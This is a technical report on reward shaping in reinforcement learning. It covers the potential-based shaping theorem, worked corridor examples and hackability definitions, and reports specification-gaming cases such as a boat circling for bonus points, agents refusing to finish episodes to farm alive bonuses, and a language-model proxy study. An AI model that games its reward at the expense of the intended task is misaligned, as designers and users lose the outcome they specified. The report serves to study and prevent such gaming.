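# Which reward terms get exploited in reinforcement learning, and whether shaping theory predicts it

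## Rewards, added terms and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision the program receives a number called the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings a higher total. Engineers have used it to train programs that play board games, fly stratospheric balloons and control robots, and they now use it to improve the answers of large language models.

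Designers usually start with a reward for the task itself, such as winning the game, and then add rewards for things that ought to help the program learn, such as staying upright, getting closer to the goal or passing a checkpoint. This practice is called reward shaping. Some of the added rewards backfire, and the program collects them while neglecting the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which added rewards can never change what the best behaviour is, so in principle a designer can tell beforehand which ones are risky.

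### A robot and a door

A robot starts in the first cell of a five-cell corridor, with a wall at the left end and a door in the fifth cell. At each time step it moves one cell left or right, but if it tries to move left from the first cell, the wall stops it and it stays put. The cell it occupies is the state, and the move it makes is the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each possible action. One run from the start to the door is an episode. The door is a terminal state, which means that the episode ends when the robot enters it and no further reward follows.

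Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for entering the door and 0 for every other move. The return is the total reward of the episode, with later rewards counting for less according to the discount factor, gamma, a number from 0 to 1. If gamma is 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full, one on the second is multiplied by 0.9, and one on the third by 0.81. A robot that walks straight to the door enters it on the fourth move and has a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. If it turns back once and loses two moves, the return drops to 0.9⁵, about 0.590. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which here means moving right in every cell.

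The choice of gamma affects which actions the robot prefers. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) works through a similar corridor with three ordinary cells. At a gamma of 0, only the cell next to the goal has an action worth anything, because the robot ignores later rewards. At a gamma of 1, every action in every cell has the same value, because the robot can always reach the goal eventually and loses nothing by taking longer. At values in between, the shortest route is best. Gamma can also be read as the chance that the episode continues after each step. At 0.9, it is as if the episode had a one in ten chance of ending at each step, which gives the robot a horizon of roughly ten steps. At 0.99, the horizon is roughly a hundred steps, and a steady stream of small rewards is worth much more.

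The robot starts with none of this information. It has to try moves, some at random, and shift its policy towards those that were followed by higher returns.

### Why designers add terms

Until the robot first enters the door, every reward it receives is zero, so it has no reason to prefer one move to another. This hardly matters in this small corridor, where a robot that wanders at random reaches the door after 20 moves on average. If the door were a hundred cells away, the average would be 10,100. Many tasks are far harder because success takes a particular sequence of actions. If a robot must make ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, blind guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the number of possible behaviours often grows exponentially with the length of an episode.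 Researchers call a reward that is zero almost everywhere sparse. Roy observes that such rewards are often natural to specify and difficult to learn from.

*Reward Shaping*, an encyclopedia entry by Wiewiora (2017), describes the practice as adding supplemental rewards to a problem's "natural" reward, which is usually the win or loss in a game and the profit in a financial problem. In this report, the base reward means this natural reward, which represents the task before anything is added to help learning. Any positive or negative reward the designer adds to it is an added term, or shaping term, written F. The agent trains on the base reward plus F and cannot tell the two apart.

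The common kinds of added term are these:

- A per-step constant is the same amount at every step until the episode ends, positive to encourage survival or negative to encourage speed.
- Proximity and progress terms reward the system for being near the goal, or for getting nearer to it.
- An event bonus is a fixed amount for each occurrence of something useful, such as passing a checkpoint.
- A novelty bonus goes to states or actions that the system has seldom tried.
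- A process reward is a score for each intermediate step of a language model's answer, as against a reward for the final result.

Some of these terms come ready-made. The documentation of mjlab, a software library for robot learning, lists a function that returns 1.0 at every step on which the episode has not ended, and recommends a positive weight on it "as a survival bonus". The library's example gives it a weight of 1.0 and also includes a penalty on joint torques with a weight of −0.0001. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* contains a function of the same name, with the comment "Reward for being alive". A designer using such a library chooses from its terms, gives each a weight and adds them up.

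A list of reward terms does not show which ones define the task and which are there to help. That depends on what the designer wants, so the same line of code can be either. A reward for each step without a fall is the base reward if the task is to keep a pole balanced, but an added term if the task is to walk to a door. Roy gives a navigation example in which a designer asks a robot to avoid obstacles because keeping the surroundings intact is a goal in its own right, not merely as a hint about how to reach its destination. A penalty for collisions therefore belongs to the base reward, even if it looks like an extra. The task has to be settled before anyone can say that a system neglected it for the sake of a term.

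### Exploitable and exploited

Return to the corridor, with gamma at 0.9, and add a progress term: a small amount c for every move that brings the robot one cell nearer to the door, and nothing for a move away from it. Now consider the robot in the fourth cell, next to the door. If it enters, it collects 1 + c and the episode ends. It can also step back, step forward, step back again, and go on like that for ever. Each step back brings nothing and each step forward brings c, so the return from pacing is

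0.9c + 0.9³c + 0.9⁵c + … = 0.9c / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74c.

With c at 0.2, entering the door is worth 1.2 and pacing about 0.95, so the best policy is still to walk straight to the door. Raising c to 0.3 makes entering worth 1.3 and pacing about 1.42. The best policy is then never to enter the door, and the return on the base reward falls from 0.729 to zero. The switch comes at a c of about 0.27. With a gamma of 0.99, it would come at just over 0.02, because the robot would give much more weight to the long run of small rewards.

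An added term is exploitable if it can make a worse policy optimal, where "worse" means a lower return on the base reward. The progress term at 0.3 is exploitable, and anyone who knows the corridor, the rewards and gamma can show this by hand, without training anything. The 1999 theorem proves that terms of a certain form are safe in every task, so they don't need this calculation.

A term is exploited if a trained system actually learns such a policy. Calculations about optimal policies can't settle whether it will, so someone has to run the training. A robot under the 0.3 term might reach the door early in training, collect the reward there, and never pace long enough to discover that pacing is slightly better. Training can also go wrong when the optimal policy is sound. Under the harmless 0.2 term, a robot that has not yet reached the door may pace for a while because pacing is the best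 thing it has found.

Whether a term gets exploited can also depend on the learning method. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly faulty reward, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer intended. An exploitable term can therefore stay in a reward for years without visible harm, then cause trouble when someone switches to a better learner.

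Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) propose a related but different criterion in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy, meaning an imperfect reward that stands in for the true one, unhackable if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true reward. This standard is very demanding because it covers every pair of policies, good and bad. Even the harmless 0.2 term fails it, because a robot that paces for ever collects more in total than one that dawdles for a long time at the wall and then walks to the door, although only the second robot does the task. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that may choose at random, two rewards can only be unhackable if one of them is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, summarise the result as requiring a proxy equivalent to the true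 reward up to scaling, and judge that requirement too restrictive to be useful.

Their own definition starts from a reference policy, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions this policy visits, and it is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. In the corridor, random wandering can serve as the reference policy. It earns an average return of about 0.27, so the 0.3 progress term, which leads to a return of zero, counts as hackable. A term that only sent the robot on a two-move detour would not, because the robot would still earn 0.590, more than it would by wandering.

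"Exploitable", as defined above, falls between the two. It compares the best policy under the combined reward with the best policy under the base reward, so the detour counts as a fault and the contest between the pacer and the dawdler does not. This is the right comparison for testing the theorem, because the theorem is about optimal policies. But it puts a slightly slower walk to the door in the same category as a robot that never arrives, so the size of the loss has to be considered separately.

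Laidlaw and colleagues also ran experiments based on their definition. They trained policies on plausible proxies in traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation and the tuning of a language model on human feedback. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true objective was short commuting times, and the two were correlated under ordinary driving. In all four settings, optimising the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward below that of the reference policy. The results show that trained systems find bad optima in settings much more realistic than a corridor. They do not show how often shaping goes wrong, because these proxies replaced the true reward, whereas a shaping term is added to it.

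### Specification gaming

Exploiting a reward term is one kind of specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block upside down. The mistake was in the description of the outcome itself, so no theory of added terms would have caught it. In another example, a boat-racing game, the mistake was in a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and did not finish the race.

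Krakovna and colleagues keep a public catalogue of such cases, which held around 60 when they described it in 2020. A catalogue like this records what people noticed and thought worth reporting, so it is better evidence that a kind of failure happens than of how often it does. Still, with catalogues and controlled experiments together, we can take each kind of added term, work out whether the theorem predicts that it can be exploited, and compare that with what trained systems did. The question is whether the terms that systems exploit are the ones the theorem would identify, and how much of the trouble has causes the theorem doesn't cover.

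## The theorem on which added terms are safe

An obvious fix for the progress term in the corridor is to make it subtract as much reward for a step back as it adds for a step forward, so that pacing yields no net reward. Ng and colleagues found the general form of this fix and proved that no term outside that form is safe in every environment.

### The two halves of the theorem

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, to express how promising the state is. In the corridor the potentials might be 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the first four cells. When the robot moves from s to a next state s′, it receives, on top of the base reward,

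F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ stands for gamma, the discount factor. A term of this form is potential-based. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the robot simply collects the rise in potential or pays for the fall.

If F is potential-based, adding it to the base reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, in every environment and for every base reward. This property is called policy invariance, and it is the sufficiency half of the theorem. The necessity half is that if F is not potential-based, then for some environment and some base reward, every policy that is optimal with F is suboptimal without it.

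### Why the added rewards cancel

The sufficiency half follows from writing out the sum. Let the robot pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. With discounting, the added term contributes these amounts to the return:

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The robot gains γΦ(s₁) on the first move and loses the same amount on the second. It gains γ²Φ(s₂) on the second and loses it on the third. After T moves, everything has cancelled except the two ends:

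γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If gamma is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, so the term contributes −Φ(s₀) in total. The robot doesn't choose its starting state, so this amount is the same for every policy. If the start is random, the expected contribution is minus the average potential of the starting states, which is also the same for every policy. If an episode ends after T steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the usual way to remove it is to set the potential of terminal states to zero. This condition matters a good deal for alive bonuses.

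Adding F changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the entire ranking of policies stays the same. A policy whose return was 0.1 below the best is still exactly 0.1 below it with F added. This is useful in practice because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

The requirement that potentials be bounded is always met when there are finitely many states. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives an example with infinitely many states where it fails. The states are the integers, and an agent starts at 0 and walks forever in either the positive or the negative direction. The designer can write any reward as a potential-based term, including one that rewards only the positive direction. The potentials then grow without limit, the leftover piece does not shrink to zero, and the term can change which direction is best.

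Ng and colleagues' own proof takes a different route, through the values of single actions. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the return the robot can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally from then on. It equals the average, over the possible next states, of the immediate reward R plus γ times the best Q-value available there:

Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

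Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. The result is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the same kind of equation for the reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The potential-based term therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

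The equation also suggests using the optimal return from s as Φ(s), which makes the best Q-value in every state zero. In the corridor, with gamma at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the door, the optimal returns from the four cells are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these as potentials and zero for the door, every move to the right brings a combined reward of 0, including the move into the door. Every other move brings a negative reward, from -0.073 for bumping into the wall to -0.19 for turning back in the fourth cell. The robot no longer has to plan, because it is penalized for each mistake immediately.

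A designer who already knew the optimal returns would not need to train an agent, so Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates instead. They used a square grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and carried a penalty of 1, so they estimated the total remaining penalty as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that estimate. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, the potential depended on how many flags it already had. They report that potentials of this kind can cut learning time substantially.

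### Testing a term

Lecture slides by Toryn Klassen on the paper by Ng and colleagues use an example with four states in a row and a goal beyond the fourth. Every move between the states gives a reward of −1, entering the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move to the right among the four states, a step right gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step left gives −1, so each round trip earns 1 and the agent collects more reward the longer it delays entering the goal.

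If the four states now have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9, each step to the right still adds an extra 3 to the reward, but each step back subtracts an extra 3. A round trip has a total reward of −2, as before. Without discounting, only differences in potential matter, so the designer could subtract 9 from every potential, making the goal's potential zero, and the rewards would be the same.

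*Shaping*, a set of course slides (Parr, 2024), turns this into a test. Without discounting, F must sum to zero over any series of moves that ends where it began. The flat bonus of 3 fails, because stepping right and back again gives 3 + 0. The potential-based version passes, because the same moves give 3 − 3. A term that passes for every loop also determines a potential, at least where the agent can get from any state to any other. If one state's potential is set to zero, the potential of each other state is the sum of F along a path to it. Every path gives the same sum because the term passes the loop test.

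The undiscounted version of the theorem assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode with probability 1. Otherwise an agent could loop forever and collect infinite reward, and policies could not be compared by their total reward. An agent whose moves sometimes go in an unintended direction meets this condition because it will eventually reach the goal by chance.

With discounting, loops no longer have to sum to zero, so the test has to compare paths. Jenner and colleagues require that any two paths with the same start, the same end and the same number of moves have the same discounted total. The lengths must match because a longer path delays the rewards that come after it, and later rewards count for less.

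The corridor also has four ordinary cells, so the same numbers work here, with gamma at 0.9. The robot can get from the first cell to the second in three moves by bumping into the wall twice and then stepping right, or by stepping right, back and right again. The progress term is 3 for each step right and 0 otherwise. The potential-based term uses potentials of 0 and 3 for the two cells, so a step right gives 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 and a step back gives 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3.

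| Path | Progress term | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 → 1 → 2 | 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 | 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 2.7 = 2.187 |
| 1 → 2 → 1 → 2 | 3 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.43 | 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 2.7 = 2.187 |

The progress term gives a higher total to the robot that paces than to the robot that waits, although both end in the same cell at the same time. The potential-based term gives them the same total, γ³Φ(2) − Φ(1).

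The potential-based term works even when its rewards seem to punish the right action. Suppose the four cells have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the door has potential 0. When the robot enters the door from the fourth cell, it collects the base reward of 1 and loses 9, for a net reward of −8. Entering is still the best action in that cell, because if the robot never enters, its added rewards total −9 over the long run and it gets no base reward.

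Parr remarks that designers sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) even though the agent discounts its rewards. In this corridor, leaving out the factor of 0.9 while keeping the same potentials makes pacing for ever the best policy. Entering the door from the fourth cell still brings −8, but stepping back and forth between the fourth and third cells now brings −3, then +3, then −3, and so on, which comes to about −1.58 with discounting.

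### A loop can pay at every step

Without discounting, a safe term never rewards a loop. With discounting, it can, so applying the same rule can lead a designer to reject safe terms. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, comes close to stating this rule when he writes that no cycle brings a net benefit from the shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the rule and points out that individual moves around a cycle can each carry a positive reward.

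The simplest case is a robot that stands still in a state with a negative potential. Let all four cells of the corridor have a potential of −10 and let the door have zero. Whenever the robot bumps into the wall, it receives

0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = +1.

It can do this for ever, and the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. It looks like an open invitation to stay at the wall. But walking earns the same +1 on every move between cells, and the move into the door earns 0 − (−10) = 10 from the added term, plus the base reward of 1. From the first cell, the walk to the door is worth

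1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 11 = 10.729.

That is the old return of 0.729 plus 10. The robot at the wall gets 10, up from zero. Any other behaviour also gains 10, so the added term gives the robot no reason to stay where it is. If it prefers to walk, the reason is still the 0.729.

So a designer has to judge a discounted term by whether the alternatives to a loop gain as much as the loop does, rather than by whether the loop's total is positive.

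### What a potential changes

If the term shifts all returns equally, it can help only by changing how learning proceeds. In a 2003 note, Wiewiora identified this effect exactly for Q-learning, a common method. The learner keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every action in every state. After each move, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted best estimate for the next state, then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way toward that sum.

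Wiewiora compared two such learners. One trains with a potential-based term. The other trains on the base reward alone, but each entry in its table starts higher by the potential of its state. He proved that if both have the same experiences, they make identical updates at every step.

Suppose the robot steps right from the corridor's second cell, which has a potential of 3, to the third, which has a potential of 6. The learner with the shaping term starts with estimates of 0 and receives F = 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, so its estimate was 2.4 too low. The other learner receives no reward, but its estimates start at 3 for the second cell and 6 for the third, so its estimate was also too low by 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. Both estimates change by the same amount, so they always differ by 3 for the second cell. That difference is the same for moving left and moving right, so it doesn't affect which move looks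 better.

The two learners also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by the differences between estimates rather than by their absolute size. Wiewiora notes that nearly all the usual rules do this, including the one that usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Under these conditions, a potential amounts to a first guess that experience then corrects, so a bad guess slows learning but cannot make the wrong policy optimal.

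Wiewiora cites earlier results on how long an agent takes to find a goal for the first time. If its initial value estimates are too low, the time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are optimistic and moves have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially. For problems small enough to store the values in a table, he advises designers to set the initial values directly and skip the shaping. He sees more use for potentials in continuous problems, where there is no table to fill in.

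Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the equivalence extends. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions unrealistically strict. Bahrpeyma accepts the equivalence when estimates are stored in a table but warns against assuming it for neural networks, where correcting one estimate also changes others. Both positions are compatible with the proof, which assumes that the two learners see the same experiences and correct one table entry at a time.

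The starting values matter even with an ideal potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a 25-by-25 grid and used the optimal returns as potentials. As in the corridor, every correct move then has a true value of zero and every wrong move a negative one. If a learner's estimates all start at zero, the estimate for a correct move stays at zero after the learner tries it, so the learner cannot distinguish that move from untried ones. If the estimates start slightly below zero, the first correct move raises its own estimate and the learner can recognise it immediately. Müller and Kudenko tried to get this benefit by adjusting the potential instead. Adding a constant to every potential changes the reward on each step by a fixed amount, which affects the learner but not the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma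 reports that such a shift measurably improved shaping in their experiments with neural networks.

The theorem therefore gives a designer no promise of faster learning. It guarantees only that the target stays where it was.

### Potentials as heights

The word "potential" comes from physics. A hiker who climbs a hill gains potential energy that depends only on the heights of the start and end, whichever path they took. A force whose effect on energy is independent of the path is called conservative, and it is always the gradient, or slope, of some height function. Jenner and colleagues extend the comparison to rewards: if Φ is the height of a state, a potential-based term is the slope along each move, adjusted for the discount factor. They proved that a bounded term gives equal totals to all infinite paths from the same start exactly when it is the slope, in this sense, of some bounded potential.

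This reading makes the path test easier to apply. In physics, one can detect a non-conservative force by going around a small loop. The counterpart here is called a diamond, a pair of two-move paths with the same start and the same end. From the second cell of the corridor, the robot can go left and come back, or go right and come back. A progress term of c gives 0.9c for the trip to the left, since the reward comes on the second move and is discounted, and c for the trip to the right. The totals differ, so the term is not potential-based. If any two moves out of the same state can lead to a common state one move later, then a term that passes on every diamond also passes on all longer paths, so a designer only has to check the diamonds.

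Jenner and colleagues also showed that in any finite environment, every reward splits into a potential-based part and a remainder with no potential-based component. The remainder is divergence-free: at each state, with suitable weights, the outgoing rewards balance the discounted incoming ones. In Klassen's four-state example, the flat bonus of 3 for each step right and nothing for each step left is the sum of a potential-based term, which gives 1.5 for a step right and −1.5 for a step left, and a term that gives 1.5 for a step in either direction. The designer wanted to reward progress but also rewarded movement itself. Because the reward for movement exceeds the penalty of 1 per move, the agent can earn a net reward by pacing back and forth.

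### What the necessity half does not imply

The progress term of 0.2 fails the path test but is harmless in the corridor, so the theorem does not imply that every term that fails the test is harmful.

The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state the claim precisely: for any term that is not potential-based, there exist a transition model and a base reward such that no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal in the original. The term is fixed first, and the environment and task are then chosen to make it fail.

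For example, suppose a road forks into two routes that reach the same place in two moves each, and the added term gives 0.5 more on the left route than on the right. The only decision is which way to turn, and the base reward is 0.25 for turning right and zero for everything else. Turning right is the only optimal policy without the added term, but with it the left route earns 0.25 more than the right, so turning left becomes the only optimal policy. If the added term differed by only 0.01 between the routes, a base reward of 0.005 for turning right would give the same result. However small the difference between two routes, it changes the optimal policy in a task where the base reward at stake is smaller still.

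Designers, however, usually know something about their environment and don't face an opponent who can choose it. Ng and colleagues allow for this in their abstract, stating that their claim holds "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for an environment with its states, actions and rewards. Their proof assumes the designer knows nothing about which states can follow which, so even a jump from one end of the grid to the other is possible.

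Rough knowledge of the environment does little to make more terms safe. Suppose the designer knows that the world is a grid and that the agent can only move to neighbouring cells, but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based terms are still the only ones that are safe in every environment that fits this description. The proof assumes only that, wherever a state can lead to two different next states, there could be separate actions that lead to each.

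Complete knowledge buys a lot more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies when the environment and the base reward are both fixed. A new reward R₂ belongs to this set if one can find a number Ψ(s) for every state such that, for every action,

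average of [R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the old reward. Here Ψ plays the part of the optimal return under the new reward. The condition allows the new reward to change how much better one action is than another, provided that the same actions come out on top.

The progress term of 0.2 meets this condition with Ψ set to about 1.417, 1.352, 1.28 and 1.2 in the first to fourth cells. In the fourth cell, entering the door gives 1.2, which equals Ψ there, and stepping back gives 0.9 × 1.28, or about 1.15. In each of the other cells, stepping right also gives that cell's Ψ, and the alternative gives less. At 0.3 the condition fails in the fourth cell, because stepping back is worth more than entering the door.

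But a designer can check this only by working out which actions are optimal, and a designer who knows that has little reason to use shaping. A potential-based term doesn't require that knowledge. Some conditions fall between these two, and later researchers have used them to build safe novelty bonuses that aren't potential-based.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues also describe a class of harmless changes that are not based on potentials. If an action has several possible outcomes, the designer can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. Suppose a robot's step to the right succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot slips and stays put. A bonus of 1 for success and a penalty of 4 for slipping average out to zero, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the added term doesn't change the value of the action. But this depends on how slippery the floor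 is. On a better floor, where the step succeeds 90% of the time, the same term averages +0.5 per attempt and gives the robot an unintended incentive to go right. A potential-based term would be harmless on both floors.

Some agents choose actions at random, with each action's probability proportional to an exponential of its advantage. Their behavior depends on how much better one action is than another, as well as on which is best, so far fewer changes to the reward are harmless. The harmless ones are potential-based terms, this kind of reallocation between outcomes, and combinations of the two. The progress term of 0.2 would change how often such an agent turned back, even though it doesn't change which action is best.

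### Hackable pairs

Policy invariance compares the winners under two rewards, whereas the unhackability standard of Skalse and colleagues compares every pair of policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

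In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which reward is the true one.

A potential-based term also passes this test, because it preserves the entire ranking. Other terms can pass either test and fail the other. The progress term of 0.2, for example, doesn't change the optimal policy but is hackable, as the pacer and the dawdler showed.

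An example by Skalse and colleagues shows the opposite. A robot can clean any selection of three rooms, and the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the robot's reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. The robot never earns more from a selection that the owner values less, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. But the two rewards have different sets of optimal policies. The owner wants all three rooms clean, while the robot gains nothing from cleaning the kitchen and may leave it dirty. The pair still counts as unhackable because the definition allows a strict preference to become a tie. If the reward covers only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, since the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

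These results depend heavily on which policies are allowed. The cleaning example has eight policies, one for each selection of rooms. Once policies can also choose actions at random in any proportion, the only unhackable pairs are those that include a constant reward and those whose two rewards rank all policies identically. Restricting the comparison to near-optimal policies does not help, because even a small region of them contains enough variety to produce a reversal.

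For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always some unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted, the points must not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, for example, if the original reward ranks one above the other, any other reward must give the same ranking, reverse it or rank them equally, so none meets the theorem's requirements. The correction excludes only degenerate cases like this one and does not affect the main conclusions of Skalse and colleagues.

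A finding that two rewards are hackable, like the necessity half of the theorem, shows only that a reversal exists. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they consider their own definition arguably too strict, partly because it is symmetric. It counts behaviours that are excellent by the true reward and poor by the proxy, even though a learner that follows the proxy will seldom come across them. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

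## Alive bonuses and time penalties

An alive bonus is a positive constant added to the reward at every step, and a time penalty is a negative one. Either can change which policy is best if the agent can influence when the episode ends, but in a task that never ends, neither favours one action over another.

### Why the last step matters

Suppose the added term pays c at every step and the task goes on for ever. Give every state the same potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ). The potential-based term is then

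F = γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = c,

which is the constant itself. With gamma at 0.99 and c at 1, every potential is −100 and every return rises by 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. The ranking of policies stays the same. A constant is also harmless if all episodes have the same fixed length, because no policy can then collect more of it than another.

If an episode ends after T moves, the shaping term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return, and it depends on the agent's actions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which a state leads to two endings. The good ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the bad one has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Apart from the starting potential, which is subtracted from both, the returns are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the bad ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

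Setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends solves the problem. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move, but that only shifts the problem one step back, because the states just before the endings can also differ in potential.

For a constant c per step, the rule requires the last move to add a lump sum of 0 − Φ, which is c/(1 − γ), or 100 in the example. An ordinary alive bonus adds 1 or nothing on the last move, so an agent that ends the episode misses about 100 in reward that the harmless version would have given it.

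If the agent is next to a goal with a reward of 50, it can enter at once, wait 100 steps and then enter, or never enter. The table gives the return for each choice, assuming that the ordinary bonus also adds 1 on the last move.

| Choice | Base reward only | With alive bonus of 1 | With bonus and lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at once | 50 | 51 | 150 |
| Wait 100 steps, then enter | 18.3 | 82.1 | 118.3 |
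| Never enter | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The ordinary bonus reverses the order of the three choices, and every extra step of delay raises the return. The lump sum adds 100 to all three and restores the original order. The corridor in which every cell had a potential of −10 worked the same way, since the move into the door gave an extra reward of 10.

Finishing would again be the better choice if the goal were worth more than 99, if the bonus were below about 0.505, or if gamma were 0.9, which would make living on worth only 10. A designer who raises gamma to make an agent more far-sighted can therefore make a harmless alive bonus exploitable without changing the reward. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko point out that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts by Sun and colleagues omitted the condition on terminal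 states, and that such a shift can change the optimal policy when episodes end.

A time penalty has the opposite effect. With c at −1, the harmless version would subtract 100 on the last move, but the ordinary penalty subtracts only 1, so the agent gains by ending the episode. If reaching the goal is the only way to end it, this pushes the agent towards the goal. But suppose there is also a pit one move away that ends the episode with no extra penalty. Jumping in gives a total return of −1. Walking n moves to the goal gives 50 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ minus the discounted penalties, which is below −1 when the goal is 42 or more moves away, so at those distances the optimal choice is the pit.

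### A walker with three bonuses

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested alive bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged character. They did ten training runs for each bonus, using the TD3 algorithm and a discount factor of 0.99. The rest of the reward favored forward speed and penalized effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. After training, they scored every policy without the bonus so that the results were comparable.

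With no alive bonus, the character learned to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it learned to balance but never took a step. The simulator's default bonus of 1 scored far better than either.

The standing character looks like the agent that refuses to enter the goal, but the incentives are different. A character that walks without falling collects the 5 as well as the reward for speed, so it earns more than one that stands still. Standing wins only because walking brings a risk of falling. Suppose walking earns 1 more per step than standing, and each step carries a probability p of a fall that ends the episode. With a bonus of b, the two are worth

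- walking: (b + 1) / (1 − 0.99(1 − p))
- standing: b / 0.01

and walking is better only if p is below 0.01/(0.99b). For a bonus of 1, that means fewer than one fall in 99 steps. For a bonus of 5, it means fewer than one in 495. A beginner meets neither standard, but the larger bonus requires about five times as much skill before walking pays off.

This fits the explanation by Reda and colleagues, who describe both failures as local minima, policies that the learner cannot improve by small changes. It also shows that the theorem doesn't predict which bonus will train the best walker. A bonus of zero is the only value that can never change the optimal policy, but it failed because the character had too little guidance to find a first gait. The bonus of 1 produced the best walker, although it can change the optimal policy in some tasks.

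Whether a survival bonus causes problems can depend on what the policy controls. Reda and colleagues also trained policies that set target joint angles for a low-level controller to track, instead of setting the joint torques directly. A fixed set of target angles is enough to hold a standing pose, so the agents easily learned to stand still and collect the bonus. The problem was worst in Walker2D. To overcome it, the researchers first trained the Walker2D agent for 180,000 steps from a wider range of starting poses, so that it learned a basic gait before they returned to the usual starting poses.

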